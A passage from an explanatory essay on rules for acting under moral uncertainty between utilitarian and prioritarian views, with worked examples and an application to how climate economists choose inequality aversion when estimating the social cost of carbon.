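| Z | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.6 |

When Nora averages, she chooses Z, which neither view ranks first. She would choose Z at any credence in prioritarianism between about 0.21 and 0.83, Y at lower credences, and X at higher ones. If she moved the reference level from 100 to 400, the range for Z would become 0.12 to 0.71. Anyone who finds the choice of scale arbitrary has a reason to look for a rule that doesn't require choosing a scale.

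### Following the most credible view

The simplest such rule is My Favourite Theory, under which people act on the view in which they have the most credence. Nora would choose Y if she had 51 per cent credence in utilitarianism and X if she had 49 per cent. The rule permits either choice at exactly 50 per cent, but it never permits Z, whatever her credence. The same small shift in credence also changes whether she may refuse Pigou-Dalton transfers. At 51 per cent she may refuse them all, because utilitarians are indifferent to them, but at 49 per cent she must accept them all.

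Nora no longer has to compare the two views' units, but she must decide what counts as one view. Tracy's favourite theory is utilitarianism, even though she gives it only 2 per cent credence, so she must choose Y even if all 98 of her prioritarian views rank X first.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, denies that cases like Tracy's refute that theory. If we object because X is very probably the right choice, we are relying on a different rule, to do whatever is most likely to be right. Over a series of choices, that rule can lead people back to where they started, but worse off. If we object because the 98 views belong together, we must have a principled way of grouping views, and My Favourite Theory can use it too. But grouping would help Tracy only when the 98 views agree. If half of them ranked Z first, she would still need to know which prioritarian view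 to follow.

Gustafsson rejects My Favourite Theory for another reason. In his main example, someone is evenly divided between two theories and is about to read a paper that will make one of them slightly more credible, but she doesn't yet know which. After reading it, she can choose an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, or an option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory requires the first option whichever theory the paper supports. On each theory, she is then only slightly more likely to get 5 than 1, so she expects less than the 4 she could have had for certain.

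The same problem arises with X, Y and Z. Suppose that Nora is about to hear an argument that will raise her credence in one of her two views to 0.6, and that the argument is equally likely to favour either view. Under My Favourite Theory, she will choose Y if it favours utilitarianism and X if it favours prioritarianism. If utilitarianism is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the argument will favour it, so the expected utilitarian score of her plan is 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.24. If prioritarianism is true, the expected prioritarian score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.76. Choosing Z whatever she hears would score 1.25 on the utilitarian view and 1.95 on the prioritarian view. Her plan is therefore worse on both views, regardless of how their units compare.

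She could avoid the loss by settling on a plan now and sticking to it, but Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore the moral evidence she was about to receive. He also extends his objection to other rules that don't compare units, including variance normalization. When there are two options and two theories that disagree, such a rule's choice depends almost entirely on which theory is more credible, so it makes the same series of choices as My Favourite Theory in his example.

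Under My Favourite Theory, Nora does not have to choose a scale, but she does need a way of deciding which views count as separate theories. The rule also gives no weight to a view with 49 per cent credence, which is a strong judgement about how much minority views should matter.

### Dividing resources between the views

Under averaging, someone torn between giving her fortune to a deworming programme and giving it to local soup kitchens should almost never split the money in proportion to her credences, even if she wants to. If an extra dollar does more expected good in one place than in the other, however much she gives, she should give everything to the better cause.

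*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd 2022) proposes a rule that does support the split. Each view has an imaginary agent, who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that view. The agents can spend their shares as they like or trade with each other. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) develops a similar model called Moral Marketplace Theory.

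Suppose Nora's fund pays for 100 grants. Each grant can give 1 unit to someone at 25, as in X, or 1.4 units to someone at 100, as in Y, and there are plenty of people at both levels. The utilitarian agent spends her 50 grants on Y and the prioritarian agent spends his 50 on X. Neither has anything to offer the other in trade, so Nora should make 50 grants of each kind.

No prioritarian function explains this equal split. A prioritarian would make all 100 grants of whichever kind she thought was worth more, and would be willing to split them only if the two kinds were worth exactly the same. For these grants, that means a unit at 25 must count exactly 1.4 times as much as a unit at 100. If we increase the Y grants to 1.6 units, the agents still divide the fund equally, but the relative weight would have to be 1.6, and no single function can give both weights. If Nora averaged instead, she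 would make 100 X grants in the first case and 100 Y grants in the second.

If she can also make Z grants, both agents can gain from a deal. Without a deal, the fund makes 50 X grants and 50 Y grants, which score 120 on the utilitarian view and 170 on the prioritarian view. With 100 Z grants, it would score 125 and 195. Kaczmarek and colleagues select the deal using John Nash's bargaining solution. They multiply the two agents' gains over what each would get without a deal, and choose the deal with the largest product. For 100 Z grants the product is 5 × 25 = 125. For 94 Z grants and 6 Y grants it is 5.9 × 21.7, or about 128, which is the highest available.

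Multiplying the prioritarian scores by 10 would multiply every product by 10 and leave the best deal unchanged, so Nora doesn't need to choose a scale. For the same reason, a view with little credence cannot dominate the decision just because its scores are large.

If Nora can carry out only one policy, she has nothing to divide between the agents. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery instead, in which each agent's chance of deciding equals her credence in that agent's view. Without a deal, X and Y are equally likely, which gives expected scores of 1.2 on the utilitarian view and 1.7 on the prioritarian view. Z scores higher on both, so the agents can agree to choose Z whoever wins. Agreeing on Z is better for both whenever her credence in prioritarianism is between 0.375 and about 0.92, and these limits don't depend on a scale.

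If only X and Y are available, the agents cannot make a deal and the lottery decides. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether people should randomize in such cases. One finds it plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore also offer a version in which the decision-maker takes the option most likely to win the lottery. When two views disagree about a choice between two options, this version matches My Favourite Theory, so Gustafsson's objection applies to it too.

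What the agents get depends heavily on their starting positions. In one of Lloyd's examples, a donor has 60 per cent credence in a view that favours global health and 40 per cent in a view that favours fighting climate change. On the first view, the value of health spending is proportional to the square root of the amount spent, while on the second, the value of climate spending is proportional to the amount itself. If failing to agree would lead to a 60:40 lottery for control of the whole budget, the health agent settles for half the money because it is averse to that risk. If it instead owns 60 per cent of the budget from the start, it gets 60 per cent.

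Ownership also weakens the case for Pigou-Dalton transfers. Kaczmarek and colleagues think that when two uses of a view's share are equally good on that view, either is appropriate. If Nora's fund could pay for such transfers, she would have to spend the prioritarian half on them, but she could spend the utilitarian half on anything utilitarians think equally good. Averaging would require her to spend the whole fund on the transfers if the only alternatives were neutral on both views.

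Bargaining can also give different results depending on how we group decisions, which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Suppose Nora faces two choices. In the first, she can give 1 unit to a person at 25 or 1.9 units to a person at 100. In the second, she can give 1 unit to a person at 25 or 1.1 units to a person at 100. If the agents bargain over each choice separately, they can't agree, and each choice goes to a lottery. If they bargain over both together, they can agree to help the person at 100 in the first choice and the person at 25 in the second. This scores 2.9 on the utilitarian view, compared with 2.5 from two lotteries, and 3.9 on the prioritarian view, compared with 3.5. If Nora averaged the two views instead, she would help the same people however she grouped the choices.

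Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the agents should bargain over all the plans that the decision-maker can settle on now. This would combine Nora's two choices without requiring her to plan her whole life. The reply seems reasonable, but it means that someone who can plan further ahead may have to treat the people at 25 and 100 differently.

Instead of choosing a scale, Nora has to decide what each agent owns and which decisions to group together. Both choices affect how much the worse-off person gets.

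### Discarding extreme scores

Some critics of averaging accept the comparison of units but object that views with very little credence can dominate the result. For instance, a 1 per cent credence in the view with γ = 3 was enough to dominate judgements about very badly off people.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define this worry formally. For a small fraction s, a rule is fanatical at level s if, whatever views and options we start with, we could add views with a total credence of at most s that would determine the final ranking on their own. They prove that averaging is fanatical at every level above zero, because we can always make the gaps between options on the added view large enough to outweigh everything else.

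Two proposed alternatives are the trimmed mean and the weighted median. The trimmed mean sorts the views by the score they give an option, discards views from the bottom for as long as their total credence is no more than s, does the same from the top, and averages the rest, weighted by credence. The weighted median is the score with at most half of the credence above it and at most half below it, or the mean of the two scores if two qualify. The trimmed rule is not fanatical at level s or below, but it is fanatical at every higher level. The median rule is not fanatical at any level below one half.

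Suppose Nora moves a tenth of her credence to the Atkinson view with γ = 2, leaving 45 per cent in each of her original views. With a reference level of 100, a unit for the person at 25 is worth 16 on the new view.

| View or rule | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Utilitarian (45%) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.25 | Y |
| 20√w (45%) | 2 | 1.4 | 1.95 | X |
| γ = 2 (10%) | 16 | 1.4 | 11.75 | X |
| Average | 2.95 | 1.4 | 2.62 | X |
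| Trimmed mean, s = 10% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Z |
| Median | 2 | 1.4 | 1.95 | X |

Averaging now favours X because of the view with γ = 2. The trimmed mean discards that view, so Nora chooses Z again, as she did earlier. Under the median rule she chooses X because the square-root view is in the middle, and she would still choose X if the most averse view had γ = 20.

A median score can also be finite when the average is infinite. If someone's credence in γ falls off as e^(−γ), the average value of a unit at 25 is infinite, but its median value is 2.6, because half of that credence is in views with γ below 0.69.

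But when one view has more than half of the credence, the median rule gives the others no weight, however much is at stake according to them. With only two views, it therefore gives the same result as My Favourite Theory unless the two have equal credence. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suspect that moderate trimming is the best compromise.

Both rules also need more information than averaging does. Sorting scores requires comparing their levels across views as well as the differences between scores, so it matters where each view sets its zero. In the table, doing nothing scores zero on every view. Suppose Nora instead scores whole outcomes by summing w over the two people for the utilitarian view, and 20√w and −10,000/w for the two prioritarian views. The three scores are then close to 125, 300 and −500 whichever policy she chooses. The utilitarian score is now the median,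 so under the median rule she should choose Y.

Scoring whole outcomes also violates separability. Adding a third person at level 1,600, whom none of the policies affects, raises the utilitarian score to about 1,725 and the square-root score to about 1,100, which makes the square-root score the median. Nora should now choose X, so no prioritarian function fits her choices. She could prevent this by always measuring benefits relative to doing nothing, but then the value she puts on an outcome depends on where people started.

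These rules protect Nora from views she thinks very unlikely, but she still needs a scale and also has to choose a zero for each view. If she trims, she also has to set the credence below which she disregards a view.

### Rules tested on artificial agents

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested similar rules on simple artificial agents in simulated trolley problems, where an agent can redirect a runaway trolley or push a man in front of it. Their Nash voting method gave each theory a limited budget of votes and weighted those votes by the agent's credence in the theory. When a compromise option like Z was available, Nash voting almost never selected it, because the more credible theory always had enough weighted votes to secure its first choice. Variance voting did select the compromise when the credences were similar.

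Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let an agent's credence in a theory vary with the action being evaluated. A robot might give less credence to utilitarianism when it lacks the computing power to predict an action's consequences. In their example, the robot can save one of two rooms, which score 1 and 0 under one theory and 4 and 3 under the other. With credences adjusted for each action, the averages are 2.2 and 2.61, so the robot saves the second room although the first scores higher under both theories. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures, and don't consider it a problem.

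Varying credences by action could lead Nora to choose a smaller benefit over a larger one for the same person. If she used a credence of 0.9 in prioritarianism to evaluate 1 unit for the person at 25, and 0.5 to evaluate 1.1 units for that person, the scores would be 1.9 and 1.65. An unreliable prediction seems a better reason to doubt the scores than to doubt the theory. Varying credences lets the designer rely less on some calculations than on others, but the designer must judge how far to reduce each theory's influence.

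### Acting only on unanimity

The most cautious rule is to prefer one outcome to another only if no view ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. If Nora consults only her two views, this rule can't rank any two of X, Y and Z, because the utilitarian order (Y, Z, X) is the reverse of the prioritarian order (X, Z, Y).

Nora may not want to restrict herself to two views, since she could be wrong about which degrees of priority are plausible. Suppose she consults utilitarianism and every possible prioritarian view. She can check whether they all agree with a test economists call generalized Lorenz dominance. For each outcome, she ranks people from worst off to best off, then finds the welfare of the worst-off person, the total for the two worst off, and so on up to the total for everyone. One outcome dominates another if its total is at least as high at every step and higher at some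 step.

When one outcome dominates another, we can get from the worse one to the better one by a series of benefits and Pigou-Dalton transfers (and perhaps by swapping people's positions). No view on Nora's list ranks an outcome lower after any of these steps. Suppose instead that neither outcome dominates, because A has the higher total welfare but B has the higher total for the three worst off. We can set a threshold T at the level of the third-worst-off person in B and add up min(w, T), as the milder sufficiency view does. In B, the three worst off contribute their full welfare and everyone above them contributes T, the most anyone can. In A, the three worst off contribute less and nobody else can contribute more than T, so B scores higher. If we add a small enough multiple of √w to min(w, T), we get a prioritarian view that also ranks B higher, while utilitarians rank A higher.

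Here are the totals for Nora's policies:

| Outcome | Worst-off person | Both people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 25 | 125 |
| X | 26 | 126 |
| Y | 25 | 126.4 |
| Z | 25.7 | 126.25 |

Every policy dominates doing nothing, but none dominates another. More generally, if she can give either 1 unit to the person at 25 or some larger amount to the person at 100, neither option is better on every view in the full set. Even if the larger amount is a thousand units, giving 1 unit to the person at 25 is better on some sufficiently averse prioritarian view.

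We can calculate how often this happens in a simple model. Suppose everyone starts at a different level and a policy changes each person's welfare by a small random amount. The amounts are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and gains and losses of any given size are equally likely. Small changes leave the order of people the same, so the policy dominates doing nothing if the running total of the changes, starting with the worst-off person, never falls below zero. By a classical theorem about random walks, the probability of this for n people is

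(2n)! / (4ⁿ · n! · n!)

The policy is equally likely to be worse than doing nothing on every view. In the remaining cases the views disagree.

| Number of people affected | Share of policies that unanimity leaves undecided |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 89% |

Many real policies help or harm most people at once, which makes agreement more likely than it is for random policies. But the table suggests that unanimity will settle few choices with mixed effects on a large population. Consulting fewer views reduces the share of choices left undecided. With only Nora's two views and normally distributed changes, that share falls from 25 to 10 per cent for two people.

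Nora can use the unanimity rule without a scale or credences, but she has to decide which views can veto a policy. A view she gives a one-in-a-million chance of being right can block a policy just as easily as one she thinks probable. Since h is itself one of the views on the full list, averaging already agrees with every unanimous verdict. The unanimity rule therefore adds nothing new for her unless she rejects averaging.

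She also needs to decide what to do when the views disagree. If she leaves things as they are, she will refuse to take 1.1 units from the person at 100 to give 1 unit to the person at 25, because utilitarians object. On the prioritarian view she started with, the gain from that transfer counts for nearly twice as much as the loss.

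## How do policy analysts handle doubt about inequality aversion?

Climate economists face a version of Nora's problem when they estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm, in today's money, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A policy that cuts emissions for less than this per ton passes a cost-benefit test. Much of the harm will fall on people in poor countries, so the estimate depends on how a dollar lost by a poor person compares with a dollar lost by a rich one. The models make this comparison using a social welfare function, usually of the Atkinson form, which has a single parameter whose value economists disagree about.

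### Money's usefulness or priority?

Economists usually call the parameter η (eta) and apply it to consumption, the value of the goods and services a person uses, not to welfare. At η = 2, a dollar counts four times as much for someone with half your consumption, just as a unit of welfare does for someone with half your welfare at γ = 2. Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Social Cost of Carbon* that this extra weight can reflect either that money is less useful to people who have more of it or that the poor have greater priority, and a utilitarian accepts only the first reason.

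Two people can agree about η and still disagree about priority. Suppose a utilitarian thinks that a person's welfare is the fourth root of her consumption, while a prioritarian thinks it is the square root but then applies g(w) = √w. Both add up the fourth roots of people's consumption, so both have an η of 0.75 and rank every distribution of money the same way. But if a painkiller would add the same amount to a rich person's welfare or a poor person's, only the prioritarian would prefer to give it to the poor person.

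In *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017) separate two sources of inequality aversion, using η for the falling usefulness of money and γ for priority to the worse-off. Their central value for each is 1, and they set welfare to zero at a subsistence income of $500 a year. With these values, the total curvature on consumption is about 2.4 for someone who consumes $1,000 a year and 1.2 for someone who consumes $50,000, so no single η can describe both people.

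Many models also use η to compare people living at different times, which can reverse its effect. Suppose that a century from now, emissions cause $100 of damage in a region that is currently a quarter as rich as the United States. If consumption there grows by 1 per cent a year, the victims will still be poorer than today's Americans, so the damage counts as $148 in today's American money at η = 1 and $219 at η = 2. If it grows by 2 per cent, the victims will be richer than today's Americans, so the damage counts as $55 at η = 1 and $30 at η = 2. A more inequality-averse analyst can therefore recommend less climate action.

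### What can taxes and foreign aid tell us?

Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2024), in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, reviewed estimates of η for comparisons between people alive at the same time. They found 24 studies, with 435 estimates, that infer it from government policies or survey answers. Most of these studies use one of three methods:

- **Leaky bucket.** Suppose we can take $1 from someone with an income of $5,000 and give it to someone with $1,000, but lose part of it on the way. Someone who would accept a loss of up to 80 cents has an η of 1, and someone who would accept up to 96 cents has an η of 2.
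- **Inverse optimum.** High taxes reduce inequality but discourage work. The analyst assumes that a government balanced these effects correctly, then finds the η that would make its actual taxes the best ones.
- **Equal sacrifice.** The analyst assumes that a tax system costs every taxpayer the same amount of utility, then finds the η that makes this true.

Studies of whole tax systems or income distributions usually put inequality aversion above 1, mostly between 1 and 2. Studies of foreign aid, or of transfers between identified people, usually put it below 1. Del Campo and colleagues found little support for values above 3.

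They also made their own estimates from aid for education in Zambia, where 89 to 94 per cent of several donors' money never arrived. If that is the most these donors would tolerate losing, their η is between 0.52 and 0.74. But donors who keep giving despite such losses might tolerate larger ones, in which case their η is higher.

Del Campo and colleagues call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policies reflect what people believe is good. Tax schedules also result from political power and bargaining, and every policy we observe might be a bad one. They still see reason to look at the estimates, because policies that emerge from democratic processes may reflect what a society values, and a government might want its climate policy to be consistent with its tax policy. A government can therefore use an estimate of 1.5 to work out which policies would be consistent with its taxes, but not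 to judge whether those taxes give the poor the right amount of priority.

Doubt like Nora's probably doesn't explain why the estimates differ. It would make aversion appear stronger when the people involved are worse off, but governments show less aversion in aid to very poor countries than in taxes at home. Suppose we ran the leaky bucket test on Nora with units of welfare instead of dollars. She would move welfare from someone at 100 to someone at 25 if at least two thirds of it arrived, and an analyst who assumed a constant γ would estimate it at 0.29. For a transfer from someone at 40,000 to someone at 10,000, she would require 95 per cent to arrive, and the estimate would be 0.03.

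Del Campo and colleagues suggest that people may dislike imposing direct losses on identified donors, and may care more about inequality in their own society. They consider it ethically highly dubious to use one value for inequality aversion at home and another abroad, because this conflicts with treating all individuals equally. Utilitarians and prioritarians both give a foreigner the same weight as a fellow citizen with the same welfare. The aid estimates may therefore reflect partiality towards fellow citizens, which neither view allows.

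### How much difference does the value make?

In an example from Del Campo and colleagues, a rich country has twice the income of a poor one and can spend $100 on a project that benefits the poor country. The project is worth funding if the benefits are at least $50 when η = 1, or at least $25 when η = 2.

Published estimates of the social cost of carbon vary by larger factors, though several ethical assumptions contribute to the variation. The first row below comes from Fleurbaey and colleagues, and the others come from *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026).

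| Change in ethical assumptions | Effect on the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| From William Nordhaus's assumptions to Nicholas Stern's | From about $8 to $85 a ton |
| Discounting the future at 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3 | From $80 to $308 a ton |
| Giving extra weight to poorer countries' losses | Up to 8 times as high |
| Valuing deaths equally worldwide, not by what people would pay to avoid the risk | From $237 to $380 a ton |

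Only the third row isolates concern for poor people alive at the same time as richer ones. The first two are mainly about how much future losses should count today.

Adler and colleagues compared a utilitarian welfare function that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year with a prioritarian one that doesn't discount it. With γ = 1, the prioritarian function gives a higher social cost of carbon whenever η is 0.5 or more. But this comparison changes two things at once. Removing the discount tends to raise the social cost of carbon, while adding priority tends to lower it if the people who pay now are worse off than the people who will suffer later. With η at zero and no discounting, they got extremely high figures, but a γ of only 0.3 was enough to prevent this, because prioritarians also care about the current generation's sacrifice.

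### Choosing one value

The simplest way to handle doubt about η is to choose one value and use it throughout. The British government's original estimate of the social cost of carbon used η = 1 to weight losses in different countries, and the German Environment Agency later did the same. Del Campo and colleagues think 1 is probably the most common value in climate economics. They find it plausible, but note that economists have rarely said much to justify it.

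Many analysts choose a value for η without saying so. If a model uses the world's average consumption in each year, a dollar lost in Niger counts the same as a dollar lost in Ireland, as if η were zero for people alive at the same time. The same model may use a positive η to discount losses to richer future generations. Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined 515 studies and found that the share giving extra weight to poorer people or regions fell from almost 40 per cent in 2000–2005 to under 5 per cent in 2020–2025.

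Some regional models go further and use Negishi weights, which cancel the extra value of a dollar in a poor region. As Fleurbaey and colleagues explain, these weights make the existing distribution between regions look optimal, however unequal it is. The weights also determine how a poor country's losses compare with a rich country's costs, so they don't make the analysis neutral, although their supporters want to keep climate policy separate from redistribution.

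### Averaging over several values

Economists who use several values of η usually do so to show how sensitive their results are to η. A reader could assign a credence to each value and calculate the credence-weighted average of the resulting social costs. This seems to avoid comparing units between views, because every figure is in dollars.

The problem remains, because the result depends on whose dollars we use to measure the damage. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide causes $10 of damage to people who consume a quarter as much as the people who would pay to prevent it. In the payers' dollars, the damage is worth $40 at η = 1 and $160 at η = 2. With equal credence in the two values, the average is $100, so spending $90 to prevent the emission is worthwhile.

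Now do the calculation in the victims' dollars. The damage is $10 whatever η is. The payers' $90 is worth $22.50 to the victims at η = 1 and $5.63 at η = 2, which averages about $14. The cost now exceeds the benefit, so the same spending is not worthwhile. (Averaging η itself gives 1.5 and a social cost of $80 in the payers' dollars, so it also rejects the spending.)

Choosing whose benefit to use as the unit sets the reference level, as in the running example, and here that level is a level of consumption. Adler and colleagues give their results in American dollars, in African dollars, and for a "World-Fair" case in which regions share the cost in proportion to their consumption. With a single welfare function, all three lead to the same decisions as long as the analyst keeps track of who pays, but they can lead to different decisions when the analyst averages over several welfare functions.

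### Keeping the views apart

JUSTICE, a climate model built by a group at Delft University of Technology, keeps ethical views separate rather than combining them into one number. *Exploring the impact of modelling assumptions on distributive justice using JUSTICE* (Biswas, Akoluk and colleagues, 2023) described the first version, which gave each view its own set of objectives. The utilitarian set contained total welfare and the amount by which temperatures overshoot a limit. The egalitarian set added a measure of inequality in consumption, the sufficientarian set added the number of people below a threshold, and the prioritarian set added the lowest income per person. An objective based on the lowest income is closer to leximin than to a sum of g(w), so that version's "prioritarian" policies were not always the ones a prioritarian in our sense would choose.

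The early results varied greatly with the scientific assumptions. With one climate sub-model and the simpler objectives, the egalitarian policy led to 12°C of warming, while the utilitarian and prioritarian policies stayed well below 2.5°C. With a more realistic sub-model called FAIR, all three policies led to at least 4°C of warming, and the utilitarian policy led to the most. At that stage, nobody could tell from the model which view called for the strictest climate policy.

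The version in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines FAIR with the economic parts of an established regional model. At every time step, each region chooses how much to cut its emissions. The program searches for Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another.

In *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026) calculated a separate set of Pareto-optimal policies for each view of justice. The prioritarian policies cut emissions more deeply in every socioeconomic scenario and placed more of the burden on developed regions, while the utilitarian policies spread it more evenly. Uncertainty about values explained over 50 per cent of the variance in how much to cut emissions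 by 2050. Uncertainty about population and economic growth came second and mattered more later in the century, and uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions mattered least.

The 50 per cent figure depends on how widely the modellers vary each input. The share due to values would probably rise if they considered a broader range of ethical views and fall if they considered only mild forms of prioritarianism. Still, the figure suggests that better climate science alone would not settle what to do by 2050.

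Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026), in *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty*, argue that combining several social objectives in a single welfare measure typically requires "contentious weighting choices" and hidden assumptions about justice. If analysts keep the views apart, policymakers can see whether a deadlock calls for more scientific evidence or for a debate about values. An average would hide this, because a social cost of $100 could be the average of $40 and $160 whether those figures reflect different ethical views or different forecasts of damage.

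But separate figures are enough to decide on a measure only when it costs less than $40 or more than $160 a ton, because both views then agree. In between, someone must still choose. Suppose a minister sees both figures, funds measures that cost $90 a ton and rejects those that cost $110. She is acting as if she had averaged the two figures and given between 42 and 58 per cent of the weight to η = 2. She may never have thought about weights, but her decision would be easier to challenge if she had stated them.

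The Delft group, Biswas and colleagues, found that the view of justice determines how regions share the cuts, while the choice among Pareto-optimal policies determines how large the cuts are overall. A policymaker who is sure that prioritarianism is correct would therefore still have to choose one of those policies.

The group has also looked for robust policies, meaning ones that perform well across different values, as in *Normatively Robust Mitigation Policy to Equitably Distribute the Remaining Carbon Budget* (2025). This approach lets policymakers decide without averaging, but they need a standard for robustness. They could choose the policy that is acceptable under the most views, or the one whose worst result under any view is least bad. Zatarain Salazar and colleagues found that preferences about robustness, as well as ethical views, significantly affect how fast the world cuts emissions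 and who makes the cuts.

### When does an estimate become a recommendation?

Some economists would rather take η from people's behaviour than from moral philosophy. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics*, argue that these economists already rely on moral reasoning. Their welfare functions add up values across people and times, and the axioms that justify this sum don't describe how people behave. If economists can accept axioms on moral grounds, they need to explain why they can't choose η on moral grounds too.

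One possible answer is that morality requires us to respect people's revealed values, much as democracy requires us to respect their votes. Kelleher and Wagner accept that economists can usefully work out what those values imply. But citizens in a democracy also argue about what everyone should value, and economists can contribute to that debate too.

Kelleher and Wagner distinguish between informing a decision and recommending one. A doctor who writes a prescription is telling the patient what to take. If an economist's η only describes how people behave, she can use her results to inform policy but not to prescribe it. To prescribe a policy, she would need to add the moral claim that policy ought to follow those values.

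Even an η chosen for moral reasons may not be enough to settle policy. It is better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse, but it doesn't follow that a surgeon may kill one patient to save five others. A welfare function ranks outcomes and can leave out rights or how an outcome came about. Kelleher and Wagner therefore think economists should arguably treat their results as inputs to policy.

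On this argument, whether an averaged η can support a recommendation depends on what was averaged. The mean of Del Campo and colleagues' 435 estimates would describe the governments and survey respondents that economists happened to study. A study that reported 20 estimates would also count 20 times as much as a study that reported one, though reporting more estimates is no reason to think its value is more likely to be correct. If an analyst instead weights moral views by her credence in them, the average expresses a moral judgement. To make that judgement transparent, she has to publish the views, the credences and the reference level.

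An analyst should also treat her doubts about how much welfare people get from consumption separately from her doubts about how much priority to give the worse off. Kelleher and Wagner favour a welfare function with a curve for each, and a third for society's attitude to risk. Evidence about people's lives can help with the first curve, but the second is a moral question. If the analyst averages over values of a single η, nobody can tell which kind of doubt produced her result, or whether new evidence should change it.

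If a government agency used the earlier example to recommend paying up to $100 a ton, it would have to defend the even split between η = 1 and η = 2 and the decision to average in the payers' dollars as moral judgements. It would also have to argue that nothing outside the welfare function, such as who caused past emissions, should change the recommendation.
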